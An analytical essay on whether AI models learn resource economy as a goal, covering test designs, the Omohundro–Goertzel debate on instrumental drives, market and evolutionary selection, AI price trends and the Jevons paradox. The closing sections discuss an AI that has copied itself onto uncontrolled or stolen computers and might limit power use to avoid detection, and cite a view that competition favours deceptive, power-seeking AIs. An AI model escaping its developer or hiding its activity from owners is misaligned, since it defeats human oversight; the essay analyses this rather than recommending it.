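A model that writes short answers after training with a length penalty might simply have learned a habit of brevity. It might instead save tokens because it has learned that this serves some other goal, such as getting a high reward, or it might value economy for its own sake. All three produce the same behaviour under training conditions, so an observer has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

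| Change | Habit of brevity | Economy as a subgoal | Economy as a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens become free, and more working would help | Stays brief | Writes more | Stays brief |
| Tokens stay expensive, and database queries now also use up something the model needs | Saves only tokens | Saves both | Saves both |
| Queries are unlimited and free | Uses them as before | Stops saving them | Keeps saving them |

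The predictions assume that the model understands the change and that a model with economy as a final goal would try to save every resource. A model could instead value only brevity for its own sake, and in these tests it would look just like a model that is brief out of habit. To tell the two apart, a researcher might offer the model a choice between ways of working and see whether it makes an extra effort to keep its answers short.

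The test must also avoid telling the model to economise. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for example, lists a cost for each tool and tells the agent to prioritise the plan with the lowest total cost. An agent that does well on it may simply be good at following instructions. Most of these experiments state a budget, and even that can work as an instruction to stay within it.

A fair test of whether a length penalty teaches general efficiency would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the penalty and one without. The researcher would give both a new task that uses a different resource, such as database queries, and explain what happens when it runs out, without mentioning saving. If the copy trained with the penalty made fewer queries than the other, training would have taught it something more general than brevity. The second copy is needed because a capable model may save a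 new resource even without the penalty, once it understands the situation.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison. The clearest evidence that models can respond to new prices comes from Liu, Tian and colleagues, who drew their prices at random, so the agents cannot have memorised them. But those agents may have been following what they took to be an instruction. L1 could still control length on new kinds of question, but the resource was still tokens. GPT-5.4 hardly changed its behaviour when its budget grew, which is evidence against efficiency being a subgoal in that setting.

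Liu, Tian and colleagues doubt that training could produce the general skill they want. They argue, but do not test, that a model trained at one set of prices could not reliably adapt when prices change or new tools appear, so they control spending with a separate planner. Their argument is more convincing for a model that has learned which tools to prefer than for one that has learned to read a price list.

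Wu, Lee and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of six models to predict whether the model needed help with a question. For most of the models, the classifiers predicted this more accurately than the model did when asked. Using these predictions to choose tool calls usually improved results under a limited budget, though often by only a few hundredths of a point. The models therefore contained some information that would have helped them economise, but they did not fully use it when deciding whether to search.

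A classifier of this kind could in principle also look inside a model for the amount of budget left. Finding it would not show that the model had a goal of saving, since a model can track a quantity without trying to conserve it. A stronger test would be to lower the model's internal number while leaving the real budget unchanged. If the model then used queries more sparingly, along with other resources that training had never penalized it for using, that would be good evidence that it represents scarcity in a general way and acts on it.

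## Pressure from competition and from those who pay

Designers decide what training penalises, partly based on what customers will buy. If customers abandon AI systems that use too many resources, the remaining systems will be fairly economical, even if none has a goal of saving anything. Omohundro's argument is about what a single machine would choose, but at least one of his critics has read it as being about which machines survive.

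### Whether the drives need rivals

Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel disagree about this in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and Goertzel is an AI researcher who founded the AGI conference series. Goertzel thinks Omohundro's case for the drives depends on evolutionary ideas. He accepts that it would seem to hold for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but thinks it fails otherwise. His counterexample is a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than human minds but have not merged into one.

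In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser replies that he also doubts the future will consist of distinct AIs competing for resources, but he never thought the argument required this. Intelligent systems plan how to reach their goals instead of just following fixed rules, and he thinks this is enough to make them pursue whatever helps.

Goertzel accepts the claim in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis that some things would help agents with a wide range of goals. He doesn't accept that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them, because he thinks this step assumes a process like natural selection, whereas people might engineer AIs carefully instead. He also points out that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals.

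Muehlhauser's reading of Omohundro is the more convincing one. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* starts from goal-seeking systems, and Omohundro derives the drive to self-improvement from their pursuit of goals. A probe alone in space with a small battery and many measurements to make has a reason to save electricity, although it has no rivals. The same reason can apply to the mindplex, even if its members don't compete. If they run on the same processors and have more work than the processors can do, the group gains when one member uses less processing time.

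Goertzel is more convincing when he doubts that real AIs will plan this way. He argues that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing compared with other intelligent processes, so a highly intelligent system may have to run partly on processes that no explicit goal controls. If he is right, a shortage of computing could make a machine less goal-directed. It would save computing by not calculating how each action serves its goal, but would then miss some of the savings Omohundro expects it to find.

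Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, objects more broadly that people treat the dangers of reward-maximising machines as dangers of AI in general. He presents an alternative, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", which treats intelligence as a system's continuing development together with its surroundings. A system with no settled goal has no settled shadow prices, so an outsider could hardly say what it was wasting. But it would still stop working if it ran out of power, which is a reason to expect some economy from it.

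### Survival without planning

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can produce economical behaviour that nobody planned. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where the travellers still moving would be, even if none of them had thought about petrol. In the same way, firms that happen to keep their costs down stay in business, and others copy them.

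Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in 2023. Natural selection needs variation, a way for later generations to keep the traits of earlier ones, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI models meet all three conditions. They differ in how much computing power they use, developers reuse the code, data and methods of successful models, and customers spend more on some models than on others.

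Suppose two models do equally good work, but one costs less per task. If the more expensive model loses a tenth of its remaining customers to the other every month, it keeps about 28% of its original customers after one year and 8% after two, even if neither model has information about its own cost.

Hendrycks worries about traits other than efficiency. He expects companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to favour AIs that gain power and deceive people when doing so is advantageous, so efficiency is only one trait that selection might produce.

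AI models already compete for customers, though Goertzel and Muehlhauser doubted that distinct AIs would compete for resources. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Customers can therefore exert this kind of selection now, whether or not advanced AIs ever form something like a mindplex.

### Firms that can afford waste

Alchian's firms survive by making a profit, even if it is not the largest possible. If every firm in an industry wastes a third of its fuel, each can stay in business until a better-run competitor arrives.

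In 1966 another American economist, Harvey Leibenstein, gave the name X-inefficiency to the waste that builds up inside firms when nothing forces them to remove it. One of his examples is two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. Then the less productive refinery got new managers and began to improve rapidly with the same workforce.

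The AI market also seems to leave room for slack. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined usage data from Microsoft's Azure platform and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet the price differences persisted. They also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, so many buyers may not notice that another model would do the same job for less.

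A high price doesn't prove that a model wastes computing. The seller may be taking a larger profit, or customers may be paying for speed, reliability or skills that the intelligence score leaves out. But if customers accept large price differences, they put little pressure on sellers to remove smaller amounts of waste.

### When fast and wasteful wins

Even strong competition can favour waste. Living cells, for example, can get energy from sugar quickly by fermentation or efficiently by respiration. Cells store usable energy in a molecule called ATP. Fermentation makes two of these from each molecule of glucose, and respiration makes about 30, though older textbooks give figures of up to 38.

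In *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) used simulations and biochemical evidence to show why less efficient cells can outcompete more efficient ones. When cells share a supply of sugar, a cell that makes ATP faster can outgrow its neighbours even if it gets less ATP from each sugar molecule.

Suppose 20 cells share 2,100 units of glucose. A thrifty cell takes one unit a minute and makes 30 ATP from it. A wasteful cell takes 20 units a minute and makes two ATP from each, or 40 ATP a minute.

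| Cells sharing the sugar | Sugar lasts | ATP per thrifty cell | ATP per wasteful cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 thrifty | 105 minutes | 3,150 | – |
| 10 thrifty, 10 wasteful | 10 minutes | 300 | 400 |
| 20 wasteful | 5.25 minutes | – | 210 |

Every cell does far better in the thrifty group than in the wasteful one. But in any mixed group the wasteful cells make more ATP than the thrifty ones, so they multiply faster and take over. A thrifty cell cannot keep the sugar it saves, because its neighbours eat it.

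Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore treat thrift as a form of cooperation. They find that it may evolve where cells are arranged in space so that they share mostly with close neighbours. In the extreme case, where thrifty and wasteful cells live in separate clumps with 2,100 units each, the thrifty cells get 15 times as much ATP and can spread.

The same could happen to AI agents. Suppose a company runs many agents on one pool of processors and keeps copying whichever finishes the most jobs per hour. It will tend to end up with agents that seize processors quickly, even if they do less with each one. If the company instead gave each agent its own daily allowance of computing, it would tend to end up with agents that get the most done with that allowance. Computing could be equally scarce in both cases, but an agent benefits from what it saves only in the second.

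Cells that make ATP quickly by fermentation waste sugar but use their enzymes efficiently. *The Warburg Effect is the result of faster ATP production by glycolysis* (2024) examines why many cells, including cancer cells, ferment sugar even when they have enough oxygen for respiration. In yeast and mammalian cells, fermentation makes more ATP per minute than respiration does from the same amount of enzyme protein, which helps a cell that has plenty of sugar but little room for enzymes. The paper's model, with only five measured parameters, predicted when the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast and mammalian cells would switch to fermentation.

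Selection seems to remove some pathways that are wasteful in every respect. In *Pareto Optimality Explanation of the Glycolytic Alternatives in Nature*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a computer to list more than 11,916 possible routes from glucose to pyruvate, a product of the first stage of breaking down sugar. They compared how much ATP each route makes with how much protein it needs. The two routes common in nature make one and two ATP, and each needs about as little protein as any route with the same yield. Evolution has apparently brought both close to the efficient frontier, with different trade-offs between ATP yield and protein.

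### What the price of AI shows

Buyers of AI face a similar trade-off between quality and cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score was falling. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

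| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

They summarise this as the cost falling by a factor of around five to ten each year. The programming estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost.

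Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose by three to 18 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of the research organisation Epoch AI attributes the rise to reasoning models, which do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them.

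Buyers who need a fixed level of ability reward developers for lowering its cost, while buyers who want the most capable model reward them for raising the score, even if that takes far more computing. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. A developer can sell to both by offering a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one.

Some of the fall in price is also unrelated to thrift. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so sellers can't easily charge far above cost. The price of a given score on the mathematics test fell 4.7-fold a year for these models and 11.7-fold for all models. Part of the difference may come from sellers accepting lower profits, which saves customers money but no electricity. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold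 yearly fall to better algorithms and other technical improvements.

Zhu's newer figures show a less dramatic fall in prices. He estimates a capability score for each model from many tests, then tracks the price per token for models of equal capability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), though it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Most of the fall came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones. The prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year on average.

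A fall of 40% is less than twofold, far below the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. They followed the models that gave the best value on particular tests and counted the tokens each one used, while Zhu averaged over all the models on sale. The periods also differ. These differences may not explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price much more slowly than those Gundlach and colleagues followed.

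The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. If one model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 10,000 for a task, the task costs 10 cents. Another that charges $5 per million but needs 30,000 costs 15 cents. Customers who compare only the price per token will pick the second model, and selection will then favour a low price per token rather than a low cost per task.

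Zhu has withdrawn a result on the price per completed task that appeared in an earlier version of his paper. Of his three measures of that price, two now have central estimates showing a rise and one a fall, but the data are consistent with no change in any of them. The main problem is that he had token counts only from July or August 2026 and had to assume that each model had always used that many. Zhu also reports a recent estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

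### Why saving can increase use

Making a task cheaper can increase the total amount of a resource that people use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this with coal in 1865, when better steam engines made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this the rebound effect when the extra use cancels some of the saving, and the Jevons paradox when the extra use exceeds the saving.

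Suppose each task now takes a fraction *r* of the computing it used to take, and the price of the task falls in the same proportion. Then

total computing used = old total × *r*^(1 − ε)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If *r* is one half and ε is 0.5, total computing falls by about 29%. If ε is 1, people do twice as many tasks and use as much computing as before. If ε is 2, they do four times as many tasks and use twice as much.

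Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, and conclude that the scope for a Jevons paradox is limited. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the computing per task would raise total computing by about 7%. But an elasticity near one also means that greater efficiency would save almost no computing. The long-run elasticity could be higher, since people need time to find new uses for cheaper models.

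Buyers can also spend their savings on quality. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk on the same research, reports that the average price of the tokens people bought stayed roughly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Hardware shows a related pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The industry therefore added much more computing capacity even as each unit became able to support about 1.8 times as much of this work. These figures do not show that efficiency gains caused the growth.

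A single machine can behave in the same way. If Omohundro's chess robot makes its search program twice as fast, it will examine twice as many positions in its two minutes. This helps it win, but doesn't reduce the time or electricity it uses in a match. An efficient AI with an open-ended goal may therefore use as many resources as an inefficient one, or more if efficiency makes further projects worthwhile.

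### Whose goal the saving serves

How the customer pays affects whether the developer or the customer wants a model to use fewer tokens. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens, which the developer sells for 10 cents and which cost four cents to produce. If a new model needs only 5,000 tokens at the same price per token, the customer saves five cents and the developer's profit falls from six cents to three. The developer gains only if the customer then buys more than twice as many tasks, or would otherwise have gone to a competitor. If the customer pays a fixed monthly fee instead, the new model saves the developer two cents per task and the customer nothing.

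These pressures might have nothing to do with the model's own goals. The developer may have trained the model to be brief by using a length penalty, or made each token cheaper with better chips and software, which don't change the model's behaviour. Falling prices for AI services are therefore some evidence of what developers and customers want, but very little evidence of the models' goals.

This matters most for an AI that no longer answers to anyone who pays, such as one that has copied itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. It would keep some of the efficiency it already had, such as a compact program and perhaps a habit of short answers. But its developer could no longer replace it with a cheaper model, and no customer could cancel a subscription. Any further economising would have to come from the AI's own goals and from what it was short of.

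An AI running on stolen computers could face quite different shortages from its developer's. Somebody else pays for the electricity, so the AI might have no reason to save it. It might have very little time before the owners noticed, which would give it a reason to work fast and wastefully. If heavy use of electricity would alert the owners, the AI would have a reason to use little, and someone looking only at the meter could think it was trying to save electricity when it was trying to hide.

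If many such AIs shared the same computers, selection could begin again even without customers. Goertzel accepts Omohundro's argument for this situation, where distinct AIs compete for resources. But unless each AI could keep what it saved, the AIs that spread might resemble the fermenting cells, taking processors quickly and getting little work from each.
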